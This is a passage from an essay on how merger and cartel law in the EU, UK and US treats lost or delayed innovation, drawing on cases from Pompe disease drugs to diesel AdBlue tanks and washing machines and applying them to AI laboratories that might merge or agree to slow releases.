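| One company's research project and the other's existing business | A market share of no more than 40 percent, and at least three other firms with independent projects of similar potential |
| Two research projects | At least three other firms with independent projects of similar potential |
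| Two companies' general research capabilities | A combined share of no more than 25 percent, both in the field of research and across the industry's research |
| One company's research project and the other's business in a supplying, purchasing or otherwise closely related market | A share of no more than 40 percent in that related market |

Suppose A is small and B has 30 percent of the market. If three other laboratories have comparable models in development, the shield would cover the deal. Officials would normally not object even if B later dropped A's model, because buyers could expect a similar model from someone else. The shield gives no special protection to a merger that stops a dangerous model, and the public may be no safer if the three other laboratories launch theirs.

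The draft also had a more generous rule for start-ups with a research project. An established company could buy one without meeting the conditions on market share or the number of other projects, as long as the buyer was neither the largest firm in the market nor a gatekeeper (a large digital platform that the EU has designated for special regulation). On its face, this would let the second-largest laboratory buy a start-up and close its project, even if nobody else was working on anything similar. The words "in principle" leave the Commission room to object, but the companies could reasonably expect approval.

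The adopted version may be stricter than the draft, which excluded gatekeepers only from the generous rule for start-ups. Oren (2026), in *EU rewrites merger rules to build global corporate champions*, reports that the shield will not cover any acquisitions by dominant digital platforms, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. If Oren is right, Google could not rely on the shield to buy a small AI developer, although the Commission might still approve the deal after a normal review.

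A post on Wolters Kluwer's competition blog, *The EU’s Draft Merger Guidelines and the “Innovation Shield”*, argues that the draft shield mostly helps smaller companies grow. When the buyer is one of the large companies usually associated with killer acquisitions, officials would be more likely to examine whether the deal entrenches its dominance. They would worry less about whether the start-up's product survives and more about whether owning it makes the buyer harder to challenge. Even a successful launch of A's model by B might harm competition if the model made B's customers much less likely to leave.

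### The United Kingdom

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviews mergers for a "substantial lessening of competition". Its 2021 guidelines cover dynamic competition, in which companies invest now to win or protect sales later. The CMA could object to the merger of A and B because A would have less reason to finish its model and B less reason to improve its own in response. It could object even if A might have failed, since the threat of A's success may already be pushing B to improve. The Enterprise Act 2002 counts "greater innovation in relation to such goods or services" as a possible benefit to customers, and doesn't limit this to safe or useful innovation. Ministers can intervene in mergers on a few public-interest grounds, such as financial stability, and can allow one that harms competition. They can add new grounds by order, so a government could include AI safety without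 a new Act of Parliament.

### Was the lost innovation desirable?

Suppose A's model would cause 200 of damage to people who never buy it, perhaps by helping criminals attack hospitals. The model still costs 60, earns 100 and takes 50 from B. A would still develop it if the companies stayed separate, and the merged company would still drop it. Officials in all three jurisdictions could find the same harm to competition as before, because the calculation doesn't include the damage.

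The 2010 US guidelines came closest to addressing whether a lost product mattered. Under their section on innovation, which also covered product variety, a merger could efficiently reduce the number of products "when variety offers little in value to customers". But this concerned products already on sale and counted only their value to customers, who could find a dangerous model very valuable.

The EU draft has no such test in its rules on innovation. It describes the harm as a lower chance "that consumers will benefit from new or improved products", which takes the benefit for granted. The introduction favours some kinds of innovation, including environmental technology and technology that helps Europe defend itself, but it doesn't identify any kind that Europe would be better off without.

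A lawyer could argue that a model useful to hackers would weaken resilience, which the draft defines as the EU market's ability to keep serving customers and recover from shocks. The definition includes the cyber security of critical infrastructure, and the European Commission recognizes that a merger can strengthen or weaken resilience. This reading is plausible, but the draft doesn't connect resilience to whether a lost innovation counts as harm.

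National governments in the EU can block a merger or impose conditions on it to protect legitimate interests other than competition, such as public security, but they cannot approve a merger that the Commission has prohibited. A government could therefore cite safety to stop two laboratories from merging, but it could not approve a prohibited merger on the grounds that it would slow them down.

Leaving safety out of merger guidelines makes more sense for medicines than for AI models. When two drug companies merge, officials can treat the loss of a promising drug as harm because a medicines regulator would have checked it before patients could buy it, and could have refused to approve it if it proved too dangerous. An AI model can usually go on sale without such approval, so merger officials have less reason to assume that someone else will stop a dangerous one.

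## What have authorities and courts done when a merger threatened innovation?

Authorities have usually objected to mergers that they expected to slow research, and companies have usually replied that the mergers would speed it up. The five cases below concern a drug, heart valves, a cancer test, pesticides and e-cigarettes. The two sides argued about how each merger would affect competition and new products, but no outcome depended on whether getting those products sooner was desirable.

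### A drug for Pompe disease

Pompe disease is a rare genetic disorder in which a missing enzyme lets glycogen build up and destroy the muscles. It is often fatal, especially in infants, and in 2001 it had no effective treatment. That September Genzyme, a large biotechnology company with its own Pompe research programme, paid about $120 million for Novazyme, a start-up of about 80 people with a rival programme. The FTC soon opened an investigation, but closed it in January 2004 without taking action, by three votes to one, with one commissioner not voting.

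The FTC had been challenging pharmaceutical mergers over lost innovation for a decade. According to *Merger Enforcement in Innovation Markets* (Wald and Feinstein, 2004), all the earlier challenges had ended in settlements that revealed little of the economic reasoning behind them. This time, three commissioners published their views.

Much of the argument concerned the Orphan Drug Act, which encourages companies to develop drugs for rare diseases. The first company to win approval for a Pompe treatment would get seven years without competition, unless someone else developed a superior drug.

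Thompson (2004), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Mozelle W. Thompson*, argued that the FTC should have presumed the merger was harmful, because Genzyme and Novazyme were the only two companies in the world working on this kind of treatment and merging them created a monopoly in the research. Before the merger, Genzyme had wanted to be first by as wide a margin as possible, so that patients would already be settled on its drug if Novazyme produced a better one. After the merger, it had no rival left to beat. Thompson also noted that Novazyme had expected to begin human trials at the end of 2001, whereas after the merger Genzyme projected a launch in 2005 and then postponed it to between 2009 and 2011.

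Muris (2004), in *Statement of Chairman Timothy J. Muris*, blamed those delays on science that proved harder than anyone expected. The FTC had found no evidence that the merger reduced spending on either programme. Muris also doubted that the two companies had been racing. People expected Novazyme's enzyme to work better than Genzyme's, but nobody expected it to arrive first, so neither company had much reason to speed up because of the other.

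Muris saw one way the merger could do harm. If Genzyme's own drug succeeded, the company might hold back Novazyme's to protect sales of the first. It might wait until the first drug's seven years of protection ran out and then get another seven for Novazyme's. But Genzyme had put Novazyme's chief executive, John Crowley, in charge of its Pompe work, and two of Crowley's children had the disease. It had also promised Novazyme's former shareholders $87.5 million if two products using Novazyme's technology won approval by certain dates. Muris thought a company that planned to delay would have done neither. Thompson replied that Crowley had left after about a year, and that the promised payments gave Genzyme a reason to miss the dates.

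Muris weighed the merger's effects under two outcomes. There was roughly a 25 percent chance that Genzyme's own drug would fail. In that case the company would certainly pursue Novazyme's, and the merger had probably sped up that work by letting scientists compare the enzymes directly. There was a 75 percent chance that Genzyme's drug would succeed, in which case the merger could at worst delay a second treatment.

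Muris also estimated that Novazyme's programme had about a 20 percent chance of success at the time of the merger. The figures are rough and refer to different dates, but if the two programmes' chances were independent, we can multiply them:

- Novazyme's drug is the only treatment: 0.25 × 0.20 = 5 percent
- Novazyme's drug is a second treatment: 0.75 × 0.20 = 15 percent

The situation in which the merger might do harm was therefore three times as likely as the one in which it would do the most good. Muris could still favour the merger, because a first treatment for a fatal disease saves many more lives than a second, and because he considered deliberate delay only "a bare theoretical possibility". Someone who thought deliberate delay likely could reach Thompson's conclusion from the same figures.

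Commissioner Harbour, the third to publish a view, had joined the FTC late in the investigation and did not vote. In *Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour*, she too would have presumed harm from a merger that left one company in control of all the research. She saw "an unequivocal slowdown" in the Novazyme programme, and thought patients benefit when separate teams try different approaches.

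The FTC (2004) wrote in its closing letter that ending the investigation was not a finding that no violation had occurred. Genzyme (2006) announced in April 2006 that US regulators had approved its drug Myozyme, the first treatment for the disease. The approval fits Muris's view that the merger would not delay the first drug, but it does not show whether an independent Novazyme would have produced a second one sooner.

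All three commissioners wanted treatments to arrive as early as possible. Muris called the early arrival of the first treatment "paramount". He also considered it a drawback of litigation that Novazyme's chief scientist would spend time in court instead of the laboratory. The commissioners could easily agree on the value of speed because patients were dying without treatment and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would test any drug before it went on sale.

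### Two heart valves

The Genzyme case never reached a judge, but in January 2026 a court blocked a merger between companies whose competing products were still in development in the United States.

Edwards Lifesciences already owned JC Medical when it agreed to buy JenaValve for $945 million. Both JC Medical and JenaValve were developing replacement heart valves for aortic regurgitation, a condition in which the aortic valve doesn't close properly and blood leaks back into the heart. Surgeons can fit the new valves through a blood vessel, without opening the chest. According to Arnold & Porter (2026), the FTC alleged that no other company was running US clinical trials of such valves. The predicted loss, according to Fierce Biotech's *FTC wins case blocking Edwards' $945M JenaValve takeover*, was that Edwards could pick one device and discard the other.

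Judge Rudolph Contreras of the federal district court in Washington heard six days of evidence from the two companies, outside parties and expert witnesses. According to Arnold & Porter's summary of his opinion, he found that the companies were competing vigorously and that a merger would end this rivalry and reduce innovation in devices still under development. Edwards then dropped the deal.

Clifford Chance's *Edwards/JenaValve* (2026) calls this the first time a court recognized a market that covers research on products not yet on sale. That claim needs a small qualification, because in 2023 an appeals court accepted a market that included research on cancer tests, though one of those tests was already on sale. Weil's *FTC's first successful judicial challenge to a pipeline-to-pipeline merger* makes the narrower claim that the FTC had never before persuaded a court to block a merger between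 companies with overlapping research products that were years from approval. That may overstate how far the products were from approval, since Fierce Biotech reports that JenaValve had already submitted its valve to the FDA.

The judge granted a preliminary injunction, which meant the judge thought the FTC would probably win a full trial. Edwards then gave up the merger, so there was no full trial or appeal. But the evidence of rivalry was stronger than in the Genzyme case, because both valves had reached large clinical trials, while Genzyme's and Novazyme's enzymes were still in early laboratory and animal research when those companies merged.

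After the ruling, Edwards said the acquisition would have been in patients' best interest, while the FTC called the ruling a victory for patients and for "U.S. healthcare innovation". As in the Pompe disease case, both sides wanted a good treatment to reach patients.

### A blood test for cancer

Illumina defended its purchase of Grail by arguing that the deal would help Grail's blood test reach patients sooner. The test, Galleri, looks for signs of many kinds of cancer at once. Illumina makes the DNA sequencing machines that Grail and other developers of such tests relied on. It had founded Grail, later sold most of it, and bought it back in August 2021 for about $7 billion while the FTC was suing to stop the deal.

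Illumina didn't sell a competing test, so the merger would not remove a rival to Grail. The FTC was concerned that Illumina would favour Grail by charging other developers more for sequencing or giving them worse service, which would delay their tests or keep them off the market. Illumina offered a binding commitment to supply all developers on equal terms for twelve years. It also argued that its experience with regulators and insurers would bring Galleri into wide use sooner and save lives.

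An FTC administrative judge sided with Illumina in 2022, but the commissioners overruled the judge in 2023 and ordered Illumina to sell Grail. In *Illumina v. FTC* (December 2023), the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit found enough evidence to support most of the commissioners' conclusions, including their rejection of the claimed benefits. It sent the case back because the commissioners had required the supply offer to remove the harm to competition entirely, when Illumina needed to show only that the offer reduced the harm until it was no longer substantial. Two days later Illumina announced that it would give up Grail anyway, and it completed the separation in June 2024.

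The FTC worried that the merger would slow progress on the other tests, while Illumina promised that it would speed up progress on Galleri. The court's reasoning doesn't prevent companies from claiming faster innovation as a benefit of a merger, but they have to show that the gain is real and that they couldn't achieve it without merging. Illumina lost because its evidence didn't show this. Genzyme had an advantage in evidence because its merger was more than two years old when the FTC decided, and Muris could point to experiments the scientists had already done.

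It was uncertain whether earlier use of Galleri would be good for patients. A false alarm can lead to scans and biopsies, and early detection of a slow-growing cancer can lead to treatment the patient never needed. Grail was already selling Galleri without FDA approval, under the rules for tests that a laboratory runs itself, and no trial had yet shown that it reduced cancer deaths. Doctors might reasonably have wanted such a trial before the test was widely used. But the appeals court had to decide whether the merger would harm competition, and it could do that without deciding how good the test was.

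### Pesticides

When the chemical companies Dow and DuPont sought to merge, the European Commission examined whether the merger would harm research across a whole industry. Only five companies in the world took new pesticides from the discovery of a molecule to sale, and the merger would have left four. The Commission approved it in March 2017 on the condition that DuPont sell major parts of its pesticide business, including almost all of its worldwide research organization. According to AlixPartners (2018), an economic consultancy, the Commission had never before required a company to sell its global research operation to protect innovation.

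In its press release, *Commission clears merger between Dow and DuPont, subject to conditions*, the European Commission predicted that the merged company would drop some projects on which Dow and DuPont were competing directly. It also expected the company to discover fewer new pesticides in the long run, including ones that nobody had yet started to develop. The Commission had compared the two companies' research projects and reported "specific evidence" that the merged company would have spent less on developing new products.

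It is much easier to check a prediction that a merged company will drop one of two competing projects than a prediction that it will make fewer discoveries over many years. An official can check the first by listing the two projects and asking which one the company would keep, but the second depends on economic theory and the companies' spending plans. RBB's *An innovative leap into the theoretical abyss* (2017) criticized the European Commission's theory as broader and more speculative than those in its other recent cases.

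AlixPartners gives two further reasons for doubt. Only about a quarter of the customers the European Commission contacted expected the merged company to produce fewer new active ingredients than the two companies would have separately. The US Justice Department also examined the merger's effect on new pesticides, and found that American market conditions didn't support a conclusion like the Commission's. Neither point is decisive. The Commission had seen the companies' internal budgets, which farmers and distributors don't see.

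The European Commission did consider the hazards of pesticides, but mostly as a reason to want more innovation. It treated safety as a part of product quality that competition helps to improve. Its competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, said competition pushes companies to develop products that are "ever safer for people and better for the environment". According to the press release, farmers also value new products that are less toxic.

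Safety also affected how the European Commission judged Dow's and DuPont's rivals. In its *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 27 marca 2017 r* (2017), the Polish version of the decision's official summary, the Commission noted that the two companies' insecticides generally had good toxicological profiles. Some competing insecticides, such as neonicotinoids, which the EU had restricted because of the danger to bees, faced heavy regulatory pressure that would probably limit their sales. The danger in rivals' products therefore counted against the merger, because Dow and DuPont would face less competition if those products left the market.

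Vestager's argument gives a strong reason to doubt that less research means less danger. If the merged company had cut its research, it might not have discovered safer replacements for pesticides already in use.

But new pesticides are not always safer. European regulators approved neonicotinoids and later restricted them. Officials could not know whether the molecules Dow and DuPont would have discovered without the merger would have been more like the replacements or the neonicotinoids. They could leave that question to the regulators who decide whether a pesticide may go on sale.

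### E-cigarettes

The FTC defended competition in e-cigarettes, a product that many people thought was already spreading too fast. Altria, which owns the maker of Marlboro cigarettes, sold its own e-cigarettes under the name MarkTen. JUUL led the market and was popular with teenagers. In October 2018 Altria told the FDA that it would withdraw its pod-based e-cigarettes, the type closest to JUUL's, because it believed such products were contributing to the rise in vaping among young people. In early December it ended the rest of its e-cigarette business. Less than two weeks later it paid $12.8 billion for 35 percent of JUUL and agreed not to compete with it.

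In its April 2020 complaint, the FTC alleged that Altria had left the market as part of the deal. It challenged both the alleged agreement and the share purchase. According to the FTC, the two companies had watched each other's prices, competed for shelf space and raced to improve their products, and consumers had lost the benefits of that competition.

In February 2022, the FTC's administrative judge, Michael Chappell, dismissed the complaint in an initial decision. He found that the FTC had not proved that Altria withdrew its products as part of an agreement with JUUL. The products had sold badly, and Altria had little prospect of winning the FDA authorization they needed to stay on sale. Other companies had also taken customers from JUUL since the deal, so the market had become more competitive. The FTC's lawyers appealed to the commissioners, but Altria gave up its stake in JUUL in March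 2023, before they had ruled. The commissioners then vacated the judge's decision and dismissed the case without a final ruling on whether the deal was lawful.

The effect of this competition on public health is hard to judge. Cheaper and better e-cigarettes might lead smokers to give up cigarettes, which are more harmful, but they might also attract teenagers who would otherwise have used no nicotine. The FTC didn't have to decide which effect was larger. Under its theory, the loss of a competitor harmed consumers, and someone who bought more e-cigarettes at a lower price counted as better off, even if addicted.

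### Delay as a defence

None of the companies in these five cases defended its merger by arguing that it would delay a product and that the delay would benefit people. Five cases are too few to show that no company has ever tried this, but a company's lawyers would have a strong reason to advise against it, because promising to release a product later would give the authority evidence for its case. Even Muris, who viewed the Genzyme merger more favourably than the other two commissioners who published their views, wrote that it would be anticompetitive for Genzyme to develop the second drug more slowly than an independent company would have.

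Muris said that officials shouldn't presume harm just because a merged company spends less on research, since it may be saving money by combining two programmes. This is an argument for accepting cheaper research, and it is strongest when the merger doesn't delay the product.

Good intentions would not be enough either. Thompson answered the argument that Crowley, as the father of two patients, could be trusted to keep the research moving by quoting the Supreme Court's statement that "good motives will not validate an otherwise anticompetitive practice". By the same reasoning, an executive who sincerely wanted to hold a product back because it was dangerous would still need to show a benefit that the law recognizes.

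Altria came closest to defending a delay. It told the FDA that it would keep its pod products off the market until the agency had authorized them or youth vaping had been addressed. But when the FTC sued, Altria argued that it had made the decision alone. It did not argue that an agreement with JUUL would be acceptable because fewer e-cigarettes would be good for the public.

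## What happened when rivals agreed to hold back a technology?

American and European authorities have brought cases against carmakers for agreeing to hold back cleaner exhaust systems. Yet the European Commission let washing-machine makers agree to stop producing their least efficient models. Whether the technology helped or harmed the public mattered in these cases, but a Dutch case about coal power plants suggests that authorities care more about whether an agreement leaves buyers better off.

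### Smog

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association under section 1 of the Sherman Act. The US District Court for the Central District of California described the charge in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970) as a conspiracy "to eliminate competition in the research, development, manufacture and installation" of pollution controls. According to Time's *Autos cooperation or conspiracy*, the government had encouraged carmakers to work together on exhaust fumes before accusing them of "hindering and delaying" the technology since 1953.

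The carmakers had agreed in 1955 to license their pollution-control patents to one another. Sharing patents can spread a good device quickly, but a company that shares every discovery gains little by making one first, a drawback William Baxter later pointed out in joint research.

Customers probably put little pressure on the carmakers to cut emissions, since a driver who pays for a cleaner exhaust gets only a tiny share of the benefit. Regulators were a bigger threat because once one company showed that a device worked, they could require every company to fit it. This may be why the settlement covered dealings with regulators as well as research. It barred the companies from sharing confidential emission technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United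 States, Inc* (1982).

No court decided whether the conspiracy had existed. A grand jury investigated for eighteen months and returned no indictment, and the companies settled without admitting anything. Cities, counties and states objected to the settlement because they wanted a judgment they could use to claim triple damages. The judge approved it in October 1969 but ordered the Justice Department to keep the grand jury's evidence so claimants could ask for it.

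Some of them sued, but in 1973, in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, a judge doubted that their claims were related to the purpose of the antitrust laws. The plaintiffs had conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay in developing the devices. The smog litigation is therefore weak evidence that an agreement delayed cleaner cars, though it is good evidence of what the Justice Department considered illegal.

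The court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) replaced the original terms for a final five years. It prohibited the companies from agreeing "to delay installation" of pollution controls or to restrict one another's decisions about when to install them. They could still do otherwise lawful joint research.

### Diesel exhaust

In July 2016 the European Commission fined Volvo/Renault, Daimler, Iveco and DAF about €2.9 billion. From 1997 to 2011 these truck makers and MAN, which escaped a fine by reporting the cartel, had coordinated their list prices. They had also coordinated when to introduce the technologies needed to meet stricter emission standards, and how to pass the cost on to customers. Because the price fixing was illegal by itself, the case left some doubt about whether coordinating only on technology would also be illegal.

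The Commission dealt with that situation in July 2021, in a case about diesel cars made by Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche. DieselNet calls the ruling the first EU cartel decision based solely on a restriction of technical development. The cars used selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which injects a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. Between June 2009 and October 2014, the companies coordinated the size of their AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills. They also exchanged estimates of how much AdBlue their cars would use.

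Tank size matters because cleaner exhaust takes more AdBlue. A hypothetical car with a 15-litre tank that has to last 15,000 kilometres can use one litre per 1,000 kilometres. At 1.5 litres per 1,000 kilometres, it would need a refill after 10,000. Once each company knew the others' plans for tanks and refills, it also knew roughly how clean their cars could be. The Commission said the companies had "removed the uncertainty about their future market conduct" on cleaning exhaust beyond the legal minimum.

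The companies' agreement was illegal whether or not it broke an emission limit. According to Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers for jeopardising* (2021), the Commission found no sign that the companies had coordinated the use of devices to cheat emission tests. Commissioner Vestager objected that they "possessed the technology to reduce harmful emissions beyond what was legally required" but had avoided competing on it. According to DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021), Vestager added that consumers had lost the chance to buy less polluting cars.

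Article 101 explicitly forbids agreements that limit technical development. The Commission treated the carmakers' conduct as a restriction by object, meaning one so likely to harm competition that officials needn't prove that it did. It fined BMW €372.8 million and Volkswagen about €502 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory*. Mondaq's *Car emissions case* reports that the Commission reduced the fines by 20 percent because the case was the first of its kind.

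Volkswagen complained that the Commission was treating technical cooperation as an antitrust violation for the first time. In *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, BMW spokesman Michael Rebstock said the talks were meant to help oil companies plan a refilling network and had no influence on BMW's cars. BMW had fitted tanks well above the agreed size, which Rebstock said the Commission recognized. BMW had an interest in playing down the agreement, but if its tanks were larger, the agreement may have done less harm than its terms suggest.

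The Commission had originally accused the carmakers of delaying or preventing the introduction of particle filters for petrol engines, which would have been closer to a coordinated slowdown. It dropped this charge for lack of evidence.

In *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter dated the same day as the decision, the European Commission's competition department listed eight kinds of cooperation between the carmakers that it saw no reason to investigate further:

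| What the carmakers did together | The department's main reasons |
|---|---|
| Developed a software platform for dosing AdBlue | Each company adapted it to its own cars, and it did not appear to make cleaning less effective |
| Focused joint development on liquid SCR systems | Each company could still develop and sell other technologies |
| Standardized the AdBlue filler neck | Drivers could use any bottle or pump |
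| Wrote specifications for parts of SCR systems | These were minimum requirements, and each company could go further |
| Discussed quality standards for AdBlue | Producers could supply one product for all the cars |
| Discussed how to warn drivers to refill | Customers did not appear to choose cars on this basis |
| Discussed a refilling network | Customers needed one, provided the companies shared only anonymous, aggregated data about demand |
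| Prepared a common position on future emission laws | They could try to influence legislation, but not use the talks to coordinate in the market |

The letter was not a formal Commission decision, but it gave companies a fairly clear idea of what was allowed. Rivals could build a component together or agree on a minimum standard if each stayed free to do better, but they could not agree on how much better each would do.

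### Washing machines

In 1997 members of CECED, the European association of household-appliance makers, agreed to stop making and importing inefficient washing machines. EU energy labels graded the machines from A to G. The companies would drop most machines in classes E, F and G by the end of 1997, and most in class D two years later. These companies accounted for about 90 percent of the European market, and more than 95 percent after others joined.

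Companies could then notify the European Commission of an agreement and ask it for an exemption. It granted one in January 2000. (The Official Journal dates the decision to January 1999, but it cites a regulation from June of that year.)

In *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000), the European Commission first found that the agreement restricted competition by object. The agreement would eliminate 1,718 of the 2,730 models available in 1995, though classes D to G made up only 10 or 11 percent of sales by 1997. Some prices would probably rise, and companies that already made only efficient machines would no longer have to compete with cheaper, less efficient ones.

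EU law allows such an agreement if it meets four conditions, now in Article 101(3). It must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. It must also give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain only necessary restrictions, and leave substantial competition.

The Commission first considered the effect on buyers. Raising a machine to class C added €6.30 to €60 to its production cost. The Commission expected buyers to recover the higher price through lower electricity bills in 9 to 40 months, and machines lasted 12 years on average. Ignoring interest, a buyer who paid €60 more and recovered it in 40 months would save €1.50 a month, or €216 over the machine's life, which is 3.6 times the extra cost. On the same basis, a buyer who recovered the extra cost in nine months would save 16 times what they had paid extra.

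The Commission then estimated the benefit of less pollution from power plants. CECED predicted how far emissions would fall by 2010, and the Commission put a price on each tonne. Multiplying the two gives these amounts, apparently for a single year:

- Carbon dioxide: 3.5 million tonnes at €41 to €61 = €144 million to €214 million
- Sulphur dioxide: 17,000 tonnes at €4,000 to €7,000 = €68 million to €119 million
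- Nitrogen oxide: 6,000 tonnes at €3,000 to €5,000 = €18 million to €30 million

The total is between €230 million and €363 million. The Commission concluded that the benefits to society would be more than seven times the increase in purchase costs. It did not state all the assumptions behind that ratio, and it acknowledged that power plants could cut the same emissions more effectively. But it wrote that buyers would receive a fair share of the environmental benefits even if they saved no money themselves.

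The Commission thought the companies needed an agreement to sell efficient machines, even if the machines were a good bargain. Buyers ignore the cost of pollution to others, it reasoned, and energy labels and information campaigns had not solved this. It also considered an agreement to aim only for an average level of efficiency across the industry, but worried that large retailers would then concentrate their orders on the less efficient machines. Laboratories that wanted to delay a model together might similarly argue that customers would leave any company that waited alone.

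The companies would still compete on price, brand and features, and could use any technical method to reach class C. CECED later reported that the average machine produced in 2001 used 0.208 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of laundry, well below the agreement's target of 0.24. Some of the 30.6 percent improvement would probably have happened without the agreement, since average energy use had already fallen 40 percent between 1978 and 1994.

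### Did it matter that the product was harmful?

The appliance makers withdrew something that harmed the public, while the carmakers, according to the authorities, had held back something that would have protected it. Anyone who favours differential technological development would want the law to treat these agreements differently.

The European Commission found a restriction by object in both the diesel and washing-machine cases, though it reached different results. In the washing-machine case, it took the harm done by inefficient machines into account only when it weighed the agreement's benefits, not when it decided whether the agreement restricted competition. Those benefits included large savings for the buyers themselves.

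In 2013, the Dutch competition authority, ACM, objected to an agreement that lacked those savings. Several energy companies had agreed to close five coal power plants early, as part of a national agreement on energy policy, and asked ACM whether this was legal. The plants made up about 10 percent of the country's generating capacity. Burning coal harms many people who never buy the electricity, but ACM concluded that the closures would violate competition law because electricity bills would rise and the environmental benefits were too small to make up for the increase.

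The benefits were small partly because the EU caps carbon dioxide emissions by issuing a limited number of tradable allowances. If the Dutch plants closed, other companies could use the plants' allowances to emit the same amount elsewhere. An agreement between two AI laboratories to slow down would have a similar problem if a third released an equally dangerous model.

Henk Don, a member of ACM's board, explained the decision in *Private arrangement in Energy Agreement to withdraw production capacity from the market*. ACM had valued the environmental benefits to electricity buyers at less than half the expected price increase, and it could not count benefits "enjoyed by other parties than these buyers". Don worried that producers would otherwise choose a public interest for themselves and harm their customers in its name. He thought a government could decide to impose costs on buyers for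 the sake of others, because it answers to voters.

That is a serious objection to letting companies decide which technologies are too dangerous. It is less persuasive when a government has no rules for a new technology and isn't likely to make them in time. Even then, the companies would have a financial interest in what they decide.

ACM's approach was stricter than the European Commission's had been in the washing-machine case. *Sustainable Competition law; Competition Law Kills Coal Closure Plan, Or Does It?* (European Law Blog, 2013) remarked that the Commission itself seemed keen to erase that precedent. The Commission's 2001 guidelines on cooperation between competitors had a chapter on environmental agreements, but its 2010 guidelines did not. The Commission added a broader chapter in 2023, which *The European Commission’s new Guidelines on Sustainability Agreements* (Little, Berg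 and colleagues, 2023) describes.

Under the 2023 guidelines, companies can count benefits to society, but only the share that reaches consumers in the market affected by the agreement. Those consumers must be part of the group that benefits or substantially overlap with it. Their share, plus any savings or other benefits they receive individually, must outweigh the harm the agreement causes them.

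If an agreement costs buyers 100 and gives society benefits worth 700, about the ratio in the washing-machine case, buyers must receive at least a seventh of the benefits. The appliance makers could probably have met this test even without the lower electricity bills, because most European households owned a washing machine. Much of the benefit from lower carbon dioxide emissions would go to people outside Europe, but reductions in the other two gases accounted for about 40 percent of the estimated benefit, more than twice the cost to buyers.

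An agreement between AI laboratories might not pass so easily. If their subscribers received only 5 percent of the same 700, they would gain 35, less than the 100 they lost. The laboratories would then need to show that subscribers also gained in some other way, perhaps because the delayed models made fewer serious mistakes.

The smog case is harder to explain as protecting buyers. Delaying pollution controls may have saved them money, but the Justice Department still sued over the loss of competition. American law has no list of conditions like the one in Article 101(3), and in the 1978 Professional Engineers case the Supreme Court refused to consider an argument that competition itself was dangerous.

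The form of an agreement matters too. The appliance makers set a minimum efficiency that each could exceed. The carmakers' agreement worked more like a maximum, even though BMW exceeded it. As Little and colleagues explain, the 2023 guidelines treat these two forms in opposite ways. An agreement to limit technology to the legal minimum for sustainability is a restriction by object. A shared sustainability standard can be presumptively lawful, but only if it is voluntary and open to all, and each company can exceed it. It must also not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, unless the participants have no more than 20 percent of any affected market.

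Laboratories could describe the same delay as a ceiling on capability or a floor for safety. They could agree not to release any model above a certain capability for a year, or they could agree that every new model must first pass certain safety tests. If the tests took a year, customers would wait just as long.

The washing-machine agreement replaced old products with newer ones. The European Commission expected it to improve efficiency by 20 percent in four years instead of eight, and counted this faster progress in the agreement's favour. A coordinated slowdown in AI, by contrast, would leave customers with the older product for longer.

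## When does an innovation do more harm than good?

An innovation does more harm than good when its expected harm, including harm to people who never buy it, exceeds its expected benefit. Whether it does can depend on when the innovation arrives, so economists have studied how quickly a society should adopt a risky technology. Their answers differ mainly because some assume the world would be safe without the technology, while others assume the world is already in danger.

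An innovation can be called dangerous if it would do more harm than good when it arrived at the speed the market would choose.

### Who is harmed, and for how long

In *Antisocial Innovation*, the law professors Buccafusco and Weinstein (2024) sort harmful innovations by whether they harm individuals, the environment, competition, workers, privacy or society as a whole. For antitrust, it matters more whether the harm falls on buyers or on other people, and whether anyone can undo it.

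Buyers may not know about a risk, or may know and buy anyway, as many smokers do. Antitrust can deal with some of the harm to buyers, because a product that injures them is a worse product, and a company with a safer one may win their business.

Competition helps less when the harm falls on third parties. Buccafusco and Weinstein give the example of pickup trucks and SUVs, which have become much larger and heavier since 2000. A heavy vehicle protects the people inside it but endangers everyone else on the road. Drivers will pay for their own safety, but few will pay extra to protect pedestrians.

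The risk of irreversible harm can make it better to launch a technology later. Suppose a technology has a 90 percent chance of producing a benefit of 100 and a 10 percent chance of causing an irreversible loss of 500. Launching it today is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40 on average. If a year of testing would show whether it is harmful, and the delay would reduce the benefit by 5, waiting is worth 0.9 × 95 = 85.5 on average, because nobody would launch the technology if it proved harmful.

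If the company could instead withdraw the product at the first sign of trouble, after a loss of only 20, launching today would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20 = 88, slightly more than waiting. The technology is not dangerous in the sense defined above in either case, since even an immediate launch does more good than harm on average. But when the harm is irreversible, waiting a year more than doubles the technology's expected value.

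### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, which let carmakers build more powerful ones. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, although doctors had long known that lead was poisonous. After five workers died at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey in 1924, the seller suspended sales while a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General investigated. The committee found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926.

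The United States began phasing out leaded petrol in the 1970s and banned it for ordinary road vehicles from 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021.

Leaded petrol gave drivers better engines but exposed everyone near a road to lead in the exhaust. Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to lead from petrol had lowered Americans' IQs by a total of 824 million points by 2015, or about 2.6 points a person. The UN Environment Programme said in 2021 that ending its use worldwide would prevent more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year and save $2.45 trillion. These estimates are rough, partly because people also absorbed lead from paint and water pipes. Governments could ban leaded petrol, but they couldn't undo the damage to children already exposed.

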